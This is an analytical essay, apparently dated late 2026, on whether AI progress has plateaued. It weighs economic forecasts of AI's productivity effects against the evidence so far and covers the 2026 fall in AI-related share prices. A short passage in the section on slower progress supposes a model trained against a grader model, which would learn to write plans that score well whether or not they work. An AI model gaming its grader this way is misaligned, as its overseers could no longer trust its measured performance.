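The people who reported a wall in 2024 were partly right. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, and concludes that OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from later stages of training. The wall was temporary, and reinforcement learning kept the models improving until progress in pretraining sped up again.

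There are several reasons for caution about the sudden drop. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, thinks OpenAI was mostly catching up, because it had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary research at once. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher whom Mowshowitz cites, suspects that the bend in the curve is an artefact of measurement. OpenAI admits that its test set is small. It is also all code, so a company could lower this loss by training on more code without improving its models at anything else.

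A rough calculation supports gw. The 2020 exponent implies that reducing the loss from 0.90 by 0.022 takes 1.6 times as much compute, far less than the fivefold yearly growth in the largest training runs, so OpenAI seems to have been getting very little from its extra computers. Reducing it by 0.156 would take about 45 times as much compute, or methods with the same effect. The exponent comes from models trained on web pages and may be quite different for OpenAI's code.

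If OpenAI was only catching up, its competitors shouldn't show the same drop. Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December. The Chinese technology site 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), reports that the curve includes an unreleased model from November with a much lower loss and a clearly higher capability score than Anthropic's best public model. This is some evidence against the catching-up account, though it comes from only one model.

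Capability indexes have so far shown no bend in early 2026. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes the gap between the loss of OpenAI's models and their measured capabilities to differences in how well models use many output tokens. Loss measures how well a model predicts one token at a time, so it misses whatever a model gains by reasoning at length.

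### More compute or better methods

The fivefold yearly growth in compute comes from money spent on chips. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that better methods have also cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 2 to 6 each year. If both figures are right, then without new spending progress would slow a lot but wouldn't stop.

Gundlach and colleagues show that the gains from better methods are hard to separate from the gains from scale. An earlier study had estimated that better methods made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed modern improvements from a small model one at a time and could explain less than a tenfold gain. Most of the rest came from innovations that help more as models grow. Compared with the LSTM, an older type of network for text, the transformer needed 8 times less compute to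 reach a fairly high loss and 29 times less to reach a lower one. At the scale of 2017's notable models, the estimated gap was 77 times.

In their reconstruction, better methods improved efficiency 3,360-fold by 2023. Switching to transformers contributed a factor of 352, and correcting the balance between training text and model size contributed another 3.7. Together, these two changes make up 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. This supports Epoch AI's suggestion that much of the progress in methods depended on growing compute, since the efficiency gains from both changes grew each year as companies bought more computers.

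Evidence from 2026 points the other way. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect and the other leader of the 2020 study, said in December that the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each, and many with far fewer, according to 机器之心. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations (6 × 175 billion weights × 300 billion tokens), by the usual rule of six operations per weight per token. Most of the 2026 models, including some that set new records, therefore used at most about 320 times as much compute as GPT-3. Fivefold growth a year for six years would have given a factor of about 15,600. Better methods, including better data and reinforcement learning, must have contributed a great deal. McCandlish's figure is for single training runs and excludes the experiments that led up to them.

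Companies can also get better results by paying for a model to reason longer on each problem. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* argues that this is not the main explanation for the recent gains. If it were, the cost of running the models would have to rise as fast as the length of the tasks they can do.

It is less clear whether reinforcement learning brings lasting acceleration or a single jump. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, that the rate of model improvement roughly doubled once at each of two companies, at OpenAI in 2024 and at Anthropic in late 2025. Many people attribute Anthropic's change to AI agents helping with research, but Anthropic could simply have started benefiting from the same training method a year later.

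### How the forecasts turned out

Most of the plateau predictions were vague, so the tests below are one way of making them precise.

| Prediction | Test | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Marcus, 2022: deep learning is hitting a wall | Within a few years, neural networks stop getting better at hard reasoning | Wrong. FrontierMath scores rose from under 2% to 94% |
| News reports, late 2024: bigger models bring weaker gains | GPT-4.5 lowers the loss by less than GPT-4 did | Right. It fell by about 0.03, compared with 0.08 |
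| Sutskever, 2024: pretraining will run out of text | Pretraining loss stops falling | Wrong so far. It fell slowly, then much faster |
| Critics of GPT-5, August 2025: progress is stalling | Epoch AI's index rises more slowly after GPT-5 than before | Wrong. It rose by 0.8 points a month from o3 to GPT-5, then by 1.2 until March 2026 |
| Ge and colleagues, February 2026: the inflection point has passed | The length of tasks that models can do at most doubles again | Probably wrong. On a stricter METR measure, Todd thought a doubling since April was on track |
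| Lunt, 2025: language models will plateau | By the end of 2027, researchers broadly agree that they have | A year to go |

Lunt's forecast looks doubtful well before its deadline. METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the abilities that matter for AI research were improving quickly and becoming harder to measure. The hundreds of mathematical problems solved in 2026 also contradict Lunt's prediction about breakthroughs, because there are too many to be accidents.

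In October 2026 Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts by several groups and concluded that nearly everyone had underestimated progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, did worst, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still predicted slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

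Forecasts about mathematics had the largest errors. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an open problem like the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. Todd had given it a 7% chance by December 2027. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted it, and Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

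Todd also scores five formal forecasts made in August 2025. Three are within the range Todd gave, including one that AI would help with 12% of work tasks by 2027. The other two missed. Todd expected 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and 23% on a competitive programming test, where AI had reached 53% a year early. Todd blames the misses partly on doubting that the faster trend after 2024 would last, and partly on misreading low scores. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as from 10% to 20%.

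Both misses were on tests whose answers a program can check, so Todd's results are weaker evidence that people underestimate AI in general. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment so far.

### Where progress has been slower

Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of the four measures it tested. The fourth was based on WeirdML, a benchmark that gives a model five attempts to submit working code for unusual machine learning problems, without outside tools. Companies haven't concentrated their reinforcement learning on that kind of work, which could explain why performance on it kept improving at the old rate.

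Sayash Kapoor and colleagues argue that benchmarks favour tasks that people can specify exactly and grade automatically, and can therefore make models look better or worse than they are in use. Their project gives agents longer, messier jobs, and people then study the records. In the first job, an agent built an iPhone app and got it into Apple's App Store. According to *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026), the whole job cost about $1,000, but writing the app cost only $25 and took 45 minutes. A benchmark that tested only the programming would have missed nearly all of the cost.

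Some of Lunt's other predictions still look reasonable. Household robots are rare, and nobody can buy a car that drives itself everywhere. Lunt also expects AI to remain bad at new jokes, clever prose and business ideas. No program can grade these, so they are hard to train for and the prediction is hard to check.

Sceptics can fairly reply that mathematics is the field where answers are easiest to check. Marcus can add that a language model working with a proof checker is partly the combination of networks and explicit rules that he recommended. But he had expected deep learning to stall without a major change of design, and in these systems a language model still finds the proof, while the checker only tests whether each step is valid.

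Training a model for other kinds of work depends a lot on how long it takes to find out whether an answer was good. A computer can run 1,000 attempts at a short program in a few minutes and reward the ones that pass. To train a model on business plans in the same way, a company would have to carry out each plan and wait perhaps a year for the result. It could have another model grade the plans instead, but then the first model would learn to write plans that the grader scores highly, whether or not they would make money.

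## Economic forecasts with the breakthroughs taken out

Most paid work has no equivalent of a proof checker, so progress in mathematics is a poor guide to what AI will add to the economy. To estimate that, economists usually list the tasks people do in their jobs, estimate how many AI could do or speed up, and multiply by the savings. Their estimates for a single decade range from under 1% to about 20%, because they disagree about how widely companies will use AI and how much better it will get.

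### Forecasts for 2030 and after

In 2017 the accounting firm PwC estimated that AI would make global GDP 14% higher in 2030, an extra $15.7 trillion, according to The Global Treasurer's *PwC sees AI boosting global growth* (2017). PwC expected more than half of the gain to come from higher labour productivity. In 2018 the consulting firm McKinsey put the gain at about $13 trillion by 2030, or 1.2 percentage points of extra growth a year. It assumed that about 70% of companies would be using at least one type of AI by then.

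PwC's specialists scored possible uses of AI from 1 to 5 on qualities such as how much time each would save consumers. They also considered whether each use was technically feasible, but they did so in 2017, when a company usually had to label a new dataset for every product. PwC's *Economic impact of AI by 2030* describes the result as a potential "size of the economic prize", not as a direct estimate of growth.

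This makes the forecast hard to test strictly, because nobody can observe what GDP would have been without AI. But it still looks far too high. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist and former White House adviser, estimated in July 2026 that AI had added perhaps half a percentage point in total to US labour productivity since 2019 (Feng, 2026, *AI真的提高了生产力了吗*). If the effect on the world economy is similar, AI would have to add more than 3% a year from 2027 to 2030 to reach 14%. US labour productivity has grown by only 2.1% a year since 2019 from all causes.

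PwC has since published scenarios for 2035. According to the news site Our Today, AI adds 15 percentage points to the world economy in the best scenario, 8 in one with less trust and cooperation, and 1 in the worst. The best case is about as large as the 2017 estimate but comes five years later.

In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues (2023) at Goldman Sachs published *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth*. They used a government database that rates the difficulty of work tasks from 1 to 7, and assumed that AI could do office tasks up to level 4, such as working out the interest cost of financing a new building. On that assumption, AI could do a quarter of US work. They estimated that AI would raise annual labour productivity growth by 1.5 percentage points for ten years, starting when about half of businesses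 had adopted it.

Goldman Sachs' *AI may start to boost US GDP in 2027* predicts that AI will add only 0.4 percentage points to annual US growth by 2034. One reason the figure is so low is that ordinary growth forecasts already include some new technology, so adding the full 1.5 points would count part of it twice. Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, reported that in October 2026 the bank still expected AI to raise productivity by 15% eventually.

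The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) is also optimistic. It predicts a "new wave of profound economic transformation", while accepting that some AI investments will fail. By contrast, the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) that AI would raise US total factor productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) adapts Acemoglu's method and estimates 1.5% by 2035. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) also starts from his method but estimates 20% over ten years.

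| Forecast | Predicted gain | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| PwC, 2017 | Global GDP 14% higher in 2030 | Useful AI products in many industries, most of which did not exist yet |
| McKinsey, 2018 | 1.2 points of extra global growth a year to 2030 | About 70% of companies using some AI |
| Hatzius and colleagues, 2023 | 1.5 points of extra US labour productivity growth a year for ten years | AI that can do office tasks of medium difficulty, and half of businesses using it before the ten years start |
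| Acemoglu, 2024 | US total factor productivity up 0.66% in ten years | No advance beyond the AI of about 2023 |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model, 2025 | US productivity and GDP up 1.5% by 2035 | Gradual spread of generative AI |
| *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, 2025 | US productivity up 20% in ten years | Better models that cut the time per task by 8% every year |

*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, by Wachter and Wachter, instead works backwards from what companies spend. The five largest US technology firms spent $380 billion on capital expenditure in 2025, and analysts expected that to roughly double in 2026. The firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match. In the model, this spending makes sense only if a boom multiplies productivity in the AI sector by about 2.7 and there is a 50% chance of another boom in each of two years, which implies a 75%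 chance of at least one more. But the calculation only infers what investors seem to believe, and they could be wrong.

### Acemoglu's sum

Acemoglu used Hulten's theorem, a standard result in economics. If a task accounts for 5% of GDP and becomes 10% cheaper, total factor productivity for the whole economy rises by about 5% × 10%, or 0.5%. For AI, he multiplied three numbers:

gain = share of work exposed to AI × share of that work worth automating × cost saving
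= 0.199 × 0.23 × 0.144 = 0.0066, or 0.66%.

In an economy with $100 billion of output, AI could help with $19.9 billion of work. Companies would find it profitable to use AI for $4.6 billion of that, and would save 14.4% of the cost, or about $0.66 billion. Spread over ten years, this is less than 0.07% of output a year, which is too small to see in national statistics.

The 19.9% comes from a study by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who judged which tasks a language model could speed up substantially. The 23% comes from a study of computer vision by Maja Svanberg and colleagues, who compared the cost of building a system for each task with the wages it would save. Acemoglu got the 27% saving on labour by averaging the gains found in two experiments, 40% in writing tasks and 14% among customer support workers. Labour makes up a little over half of the total cost of the exposed tasks, so a 27%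 saving on labour cuts the total by 14.4%.

Acemoglu thought even 0.66% was probably too high. In both experiments it was fairly easy to tell whether the work was good. Many other jobs depend on context and have no clear measure of success, so AI may help with them less. He lowered his estimate to 0.53% to allow for this. He expected GDP to rise by slightly more than productivity, around 1%, because companies would also invest more.

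### Freezing AI at today's level

Acemoglu's calculation doesn't include any future breakthroughs, so it is a good starting point for imagining a world in which AI stops improving. Even then, prices could fall and more companies could adopt AI.

The 23% is the obvious number to raise, because companies don't have to build a separate language model for each task, and running a model of a given quality is getting cheaper. If companies eventually found it profitable to use AI for, as an illustration, 60% of exposed tasks, the gain would rise to 0.199 × 0.60 × 0.144, or 1.7%. If it were profitable for every exposed task, the gain would still be only 2.9%.

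But the experiments behind the 14.4% used early language models, so they don't represent today's AI. In the newer experiments in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, consultants, data analysts and managers were 1.81 times as productive with AI as without it, so they needed about 45% less time for each task. If labour is 57% of costs, the total saving is 25.6%.

Acemoglu's estimate of the share of exposed work may also be too low. The Penn Wharton Budget Model estimates that generative AI could automate work that earns 40% of US labour income, about twice his estimate.

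| Assumptions | Exposed | Profitable | Cost saving | Gain in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's original | 19.9% | 23% | 14.4% | 0.66% |
| More tasks become profitable | 19.9% | 60% | 14.4% | 1.7% |
| Every exposed task is profitable | 19.9% | 100% | 14.4% | 2.9% |
| 60% profitable, with the newer time savings | 19.9% | 60% | 25.6% | 3.1% |
| The same, with 40% of work exposed | 40% | 60% | 25.6% | 6.1% |

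A reasonable range for the gain from AI frozen at roughly today's level is therefore about 2% to 6% over ten years. The top of the range would be a large gain from one technology, worth almost 0.6 percentage points of growth a year. Once companies had adopted AI wherever it was profitable, growth would return to its old rate, although output would stay higher.

The 20% estimate in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* depends much more on future progress. It assumes that models will keep cutting the time per task by 8% a year, so that halfway through the decade AI will raise productivity in exposed tasks by 175.1%. The estimate is therefore 19.9% × 175.1% × 57%, or about 20%. Without further progress, it would be 19.9% × 81.3% × 57%, or about 9%.

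Even 9% is too high by Acemoglu's method, because the calculation leaves out whether using AI is profitable. It also treats a productivity gain as a cost saving. A worker who is 2.75 times as productive needs 64% less time for a task, and no task can become 175% cheaper. Correcting this reduces the 20% to about 7%, before accounting for profitability. The correction is too large if companies respond to cheaper analysis by doing much more of it, but the original figure is still hard to defend.

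### Why Goldman's figure is so much larger

Goldman's 1.5 percentage points a year add up to about 16% over ten years. Part of the difference from Acemoglu's 0.66% is that Acemoglu forecast total factor productivity, while Goldman forecast labour productivity, which also rises when companies give workers more equipment. Dividing total factor productivity growth by labour's share of income, about 0.6, roughly converts it to labour productivity growth. This raises Acemoglu's figure to 1.1%, but Goldman's is still about 14 times as large.

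The share of work exposed to AI explains very little of the gap between the two forecasts, because Goldman's 25% is only 1.25 times Acemoglu's 20%. The biggest difference is in how much of that work companies will hand over to AI. Acemoglu assumed 23%, while Goldman in effect assumed all of it, a share 4.3 times as large. The remaining factor of 2 to 3 comes from how much AI helps each worker.

In their forecast for Goldman Sachs, Hatzius and colleagues relied on studies of companies that had adopted earlier kinds of AI. Labour productivity at these companies typically grew 2 to 3 percentage points a year faster after adoption. But well-run companies may have adopted AI first, so some of the extra growth could have had other causes. The forecast depends heavily on these studies, since the boost to productivity growth was still about 1.2 points a year when the economists assumed that AI would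 displace nobody.

They also tested how much the result depended on AI's abilities. If AI could do only level 2 tasks, such as skimming a short article for the main point, the boost would be 0.3 points a year. If it could do level 6 tasks, such as analysing the cost of medical care at every US hospital, the boost would be 2.9 points.

Stopping AI progress in late 2026 would lower Goldman's forecast less than these figures suggest. Its baseline assumed AI that could review a budget or fill in tax forms, which today's models can usually do. The forecast still depends on companies using them. If adoption takes 20 years instead of 10, the annual boost is roughly half as large.

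### New tasks, faster science and harder tasks

*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, accuses Acemoglu of claiming to cover AI's whole effect on the economy while leaving out the most important parts, including new kinds of work. Hatzius and colleagues cite a study by David Autor and others which found that 60% of US workers are in occupations that didn't exist in 1940. At a constant rate, this would be about 11% of workers per decade, so new occupations could matter within the period Acemoglu studied. Acemoglu answers that some new tasks may be harmful. For example, companies could earn money from AI that manipulates people online, which would raise GDP while making people worse off.

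Science may be an even bigger omission. Suppose total factor productivity normally grows by 1% a year and AI makes research 20% more productive (an invented but fairly modest figure). Growth would rise to 1.2% a year, and after ten years productivity would be about 2% higher than it would otherwise have been. That is three times Acemoglu's whole estimate.

But parts of research that AI can't speed up would limit the gain. If a drug takes two years to discover and eight years to test, an AI that finds drugs instantly shortens the process from ten years to eight. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) reviews economic models with bottlenecks like this. In one model, growth can still accelerate without limit, but only if AI takes over the remaining tasks quickly enough.

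Acemoglu also treated the list of exposed tasks as fixed, although better models keep making it longer. This is a strong objection to using 0.66% as a forecast, but it doesn't apply in the frozen world, where the list is fixed. New occupations and faster research could still raise the 2% to 6% range there, because people would keep finding uses for the AI they had.

### The advances that larger forecasts need

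Furman expects US labour productivity growth to rise from about 1.5% to 2.5% a year, which would make output per hour about 10% higher after ten years than it would otherwise be. He is optimistic partly because companies use only a small fraction of what existing models can do. He doesn't expect the 10% annual growth that some people in Silicon Valley hope for. Growth that fast would need AI to do most kinds of work, including the jobs that would otherwise limit overall growth.

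Much of that work is open-ended. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on tasks with easily verified answers and on tasks without them. They asked leading AI agents to do open-ended AI research and write papers about it, and expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the results.

| Missing advance | Why large forecasts need it | State in late 2026 |
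|---|---|---|
| Learning on the job | Employees get better as they learn how their company works | Models can keep notes and search company records, but a customer's corrections generally don't change their weights |
| Reliable long, open-ended work | Many jobs consist of projects that last months and have no answer key | An agent can get an app into Apple's App Store, but results are much worse where success is hard to check |
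| AI that does AI research | It could supply the other advances sooner | AI did 26% of Anthropic's research and development work in August with only broad direction, but reviewers rejected papers that agents wrote alone |
| Capable robots | Physical work would otherwise limit growth | Waymo runs driverless taxis in 15 US cities, but household robots are rare |

The two results on AI research are compatible. Anthropic's figure counts pieces of work within projects that people chose and oversaw, while the agents that produced the rejected papers had to handle a whole project and judge whether it was worthwhile. A company can therefore get a lot of help from AI long before AI can run its research unsupervised.

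Robots matter less to the medium-sized forecasts. Goldman's baseline excludes occupations that consist mainly of physical or outdoor work, so its forecast doesn't depend on good robots. Including those occupations would raise the share of exposed work from 25% to 35%. A forecast of 10% annual growth probably does depend on good robots, because software that automates office work can't build houses or look after patients.

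### The measured effects so far

The clearest effect of AI on US GDP comes from building data centres. Furman (2026) simulated this effect in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, using the Federal Reserve's main economic model. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend. About three-quarters of that went on imports, which don't count towards US GDP. The remaining quarter is about 0.3% of GDP, and the full simulation gives the same figure. The rise in AI share prices, which made people feel richer and spend more, brings the total to 0.6%.

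These gains come entirely from extra demand. Furman left productivity out of the simulation, so the 0.3% would be the same even if the data centres were never used. He thinks AI has also begun to raise productivity, but calls the signs "debatable and not large".

Annual US productivity growth has recently risen from 1.5% to 2.2%. If this lasted, GDP per person would be 7% higher after a decade than it would otherwise have been, according to the economist Chad Syverson (2026). That gain would be substantial, but productivity grew even faster from 1995 to 2004, by nearly 3% a year. Syverson thinks AI becomes a more plausible cause the longer the improvement continues.

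Other economists doubt that AI has contributed much to the pickup. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, concludes that it mostly began before generative AI had spread. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* notes that companies also produce more per worker when they use their existing staff and machines more intensively, and finds that the apparent technology boom disappears after adjusting for this. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, told Feng that total factor productivity had fallen in 2026. However, the official figures may miss some of AI's benefits. RAND, a research institute, points out that GDP largely ignores the value of free services such as chatbots.

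Adoption is easier to measure. In September 2023, 3.7% of US businesses told the Census Bureau that they had used AI in the past two weeks to produce goods or services. By late 2025 it was about 10%. The bureau then asked about AI in any business function, and this broader question raised the figure to about 18%, according to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026). *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the figure had reached 25.0% by December 2026, which was real growth, and was over 60% among computing and publishing firms.

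If adoption keeps growing by about seven percentage points a year, half of US businesses will use AI by around mid-2030. The ten years of faster productivity growth that Goldman forecasts would begin then.

Many of today's users don't use AI much. In a Gallup survey for the third quarter of 2026, 53% of US employees said they used it at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported some effect on operating profit, about the same share as before.

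AI's effect on employment also looks small. When the Census Bureau asked businesses in the winter of 2025–26 whether AI had changed their number of employees over the past six months, 95.7% said it hadn't. The rest were almost evenly divided between increases and decreases. Between May 2023 and October 2026, Goldman counted 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI, an average of about 5,000 a month. The count misses companies that stopped hiring, and Goldman finds weaker job growth in industries that use AI more.

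*No Signs of AI Payoff Outside the Tech Sector*, by Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, is more negative than any of these surveys. Slok writes that AI has delivered "zero financial payoff to corporate America outside of tech". Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI’s boost to the U.S. economy is nearing its peak, Goldman says*, reports that profit margins and inflation-adjusted revenue per worker are rising at the seven largest technology companies but flat across the rest of the S&P 500. Slok argues that most companies don't need the latest model and won't pay for it, much as Hanson said of deep learning in 2016.

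Flat averages are consistent with some gains from AI. If one company in ten raised its revenue per worker by 3%, the average would rise by only 0.3%, which ordinary changes in business conditions could easily hide. Competition can also force companies to pass the gains on to customers through lower prices, leaving margins unchanged. But Slok's figures are evidence against any forecast that needed large gains by now.

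### Delay or a small effect

Optimists say AI's economic effects lag behind its abilities because companies first have to retrain staff and reorganise their work. Official statistics count the hours spent on this but mostly ignore the know-how it creates, so measured productivity can fall before it rises. Economists call this pattern the productivity J-curve.

Suppose a company has 100 workers who each produce one unit a day, and it moves five of them from production to redesigning its work around AI. Output falls to 95 units a day with the same 100 workers, so measured productivity drops by 5%. If the redesign later lets all 100 workers produce 1.1 units a day each, productivity is then 10% higher than at the start.

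Furman divides companies into three groups. Some have hired people to work out how to use AI but have not yet benefited. Most have hardly started. Perhaps 10% have learned to use it well and made large gains. In an example with invented numbers, if 10% of companies gain 10%, 20% lose 4% and the rest see no change, average productivity rises by only 0.2%. If every company eventually did as well as the successful ones, average productivity would rise by 10%.

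Electricity is the usual precedent. Before it, factories were built around a large central engine that drove the machines through belts. Rinehart (2026) explained in Senate testimony that electric power allowed a different kind of factory, but only if manufacturers were willing to redesign their plants. Hatzius and colleagues found that the productivity booms from the electric motor and the personal computer began about 20 years after the breakthrough, when roughly half of businesses had adopted the technology. If AI followed the same timetable from ChatGPT's release, its productivity boom would begin in the early 2040s.

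Some optimists think the productivity gains have already begun. In February 2026 the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson argued that US productivity growth had roughly doubled in 2025 and that the economy was entering the "harvest phase" of the J-curve (Ma 2026, *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*). Mihov's figures for 2026 make this view look premature.

Part of the gain could also be delayed until a recession. Joseph Briggs of Goldman found that the share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerical work and machine operation, held steady while the economy was growing and fell sharply in downturns. Companies that could already replace some of their staff with AI may put off doing so until sales fall.

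The other explanation is that the effect really is small. AI may be excellent at tasks that take up little of most people's working day, and checking its work may take much of the time it saves. Slok suspects that cheap intelligence will be hard to turn into profit because intelligence in business is "mostly judgment". The electricity comparison is also biased, since people remember the slow technologies that eventually transformed the economy and forget those that never did.

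Both explanations currently fit the national figures, but they predict different results for companies that adopted AI early. If the problem is delay, these companies should begin to produce more per worker than their competitors as they finish reorganising. If they still don't after five years of heavy use, a small effect will be the better explanation. This test will be possible around 2030 for many companies outside technology. Anyone who blames delay should say in advance how long it will last, because otherwise no disappointing figure could be evidence against that explanation.

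Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan are closer to the delay view. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but at a pace set mainly by how fast people and organisations change. Narayanan and Kapoor had already compared AI with electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. In their 2026 article, the three criticise both people who think superintelligence would overcome such obstacles easily and people who treat existing institutions as fixed. If clinical trials delay new drugs, for instance, they ask whether regulators could make trials faster and whether computer simulations could replace some of the testing.

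In their view, another breakthrough in AI might do less for the economy over the next few years than changes in how companies and regulators work. They don't estimate how long those changes will take, so their view is hard to turn into a forecast. New companies may avoid some of the delay because they have no old way of working to replace. Slok reports that venture-backed companies are spending more and more on AI while established ones cut back, so the first clear gains outside the technology giants may come from businesses too young to be in the S&P 500.

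## The investment boom and the fall in AI shares in 2026

Productivity gains from AI may take decades to arrive, but technology companies are paying for data centres now. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) reports a Goldman Sachs model that puts AI capital expenditure at about $765 billion in 2026 and $1.6 trillion in 2031. Much of the money comes from the five largest US technology companies, which spent $380 billion on capital expenditure in 2025. Investors also put $285.9 billion into private US AI companies that year. The two figures for 2025 overlap because start-ups spend part of what they raise on renting computers from those large companies.

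Nvidia has received a large share of this spending. In one quarter in early 2026, its revenue was $81.6 billion, of which $75.2 billion came from data centres. The companies that sell AI models earn much less. At the end of November, OpenAI had annualised revenue (a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve) of about $50 billion, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). That was roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below the company's target for the quarter. Anthropic's revenue growth also slowed in the third quarter, according to The Information's *How Anthropic Upstaged OpenAI on Road to Blockbuster IPO*.

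A simple calculation gives an idea of what the data centres have to earn. If equipment costs K, lasts n years and has to return a fraction r a year, it must bring in

K × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

every year. With K = $765 billion, a 10% return and a life of five years, that is about $202 billion a year. If the equipment lasts only three years, it is $308 billion. Electricity and staff cost extra, and this covers only what companies spent in 2026. But the data centres also run older businesses such as search and advertising, so chatbots and agents don't have to pay for everything.

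### Debt and suppliers who finance their customers

A company that builds data centres out of its profits can survive a bad year more easily than one that borrows. Say a data centre earns $8 billion a year after running costs, and its owner pays 7% interest on $80 billion of debt. The interest is $5.6 billion, which leaves $2.4 billion. If earnings fall by a third, to $5.3 billion, the owner can no longer pay the interest, although an owner without debt would still be making money. (These numbers are invented, but the US government itself was paying about 5% on ten-year debt in early December.)

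In a Bank of America survey in November, 38% of fund managers said a credit event, such as a default, was most likely to start with the bonds of AI hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud data centres. This was the most common answer. Private credit came second with 30%, as *Fund Managers Cut Their Tech Overweight by the Most Since 2006* (2026) reports.

Nvidia also invests in companies that use its chips. In September 2025, it announced a plan to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI. If a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a laboratory and the laboratory spends it on the chipmaker's products, the chipmaker reports $10 billion of sales although no outside customer has paid for anything. This can work out well if the laboratory later finds enough customers, but otherwise the chipmaker loses both its investment and a big buyer. Wang and Chen list such circular financing among the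 things that could be inflating the value of AI laboratories.

### The fall in share prices

Nvidia's shares reached $243.37 in early October. By 20 November the company had lost more than $2.5 trillion in market value, according to Bomey. In early December the shares were 43% below their peak and would have to rise 75% to regain it, according to *Nvidia-Aktie 43% unter Allzeithoch* (2026).

Several causes of the fall concern only Nvidia. Besides the scandal around its chief executive, US regulators were investigating its accounting, and senators questioned the chief executive on 3 December about the suspected diversion of chips. Nvidia's shares fell 7.8% the next day after a report that the company would miss the deadline for its quarterly accounts.

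But Nvidia's own problems can't explain why Oracle, which rents out AI data centres, fell to its lowest price in more than three years on 4 December. The chip companies AMD and Broadcom also fell sharply. AI shares pulled the market down that morning even though most US shares were rising, according to the Associated Press's *Nvidia and other AI stocks drag down Wall Street* (2026). Bomey gives wider reasons, including tighter credit, doubts about whether AI spending can last, and the November elections, in which voters overwhelmingly backed moratoriums on data centres.

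Anthropic went public on 19 November in the largest stock market listing ever. It sold shares at $83 each and raised $81.3 billion, plus $26 billion from a private sale, according to *Anthropic Shares Sink Below $83 IPO Price* (Faisal, 2026). The share price then swung widely.

| Date | Anthropic share price | Compared with $83 |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November, opening | $111.50 | +34% |
| 20 November, close | $88.91 | +7% |
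| 24 November, close | $81.91 | −1% |
| 30 November, close | $106.45 | +28% |
| 3 December, highest | $123.18 | +48% |

Faridi (2026), in *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*, gives the price for 24 November, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026) gives the record price. On 30 November the shares rose almost 16% after Anthropic said it would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. 정 (2026), in *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승*, suggests that investors liked the company's caution and that some were buying after the earlier fall. Anthropic will join the Nasdaq-100, an index of large companies, less than a month after listing, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Is Riding High On Wall Street After its IPO* (2026).

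Investors therefore seem to be losing confidence in the companies that sell chips and data centres more than in AI itself. Two weeks of trading in one laboratory's shares is weak evidence for this, but Bank of America's survey also supports it. The survey covered 169 investors managing $461 billion (John, 2026, *Investors slashed tech exposure allocations by most since 2006*). A record 38% thought that companies were investing too much, and 52% expected at least one hyperscaler to announce a cut in capital expenditure within six months. Only 16% wanted companies to spend more.

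The share of fund managers who called an AI bubble the biggest risk rose from 23% to 34% in a month, according to Kommersant's *Bank of America* (2026). But they were not in a panic. Only 3% expected a recession, and managers who held more technology shares than their benchmark still outnumbered those who held less, although the difference fell from 37 percentage points in October to 12 in November, the biggest monthly drop since 2006. The results came out three days before Nvidia's 14% fall, so the managers may since have become gloomier.

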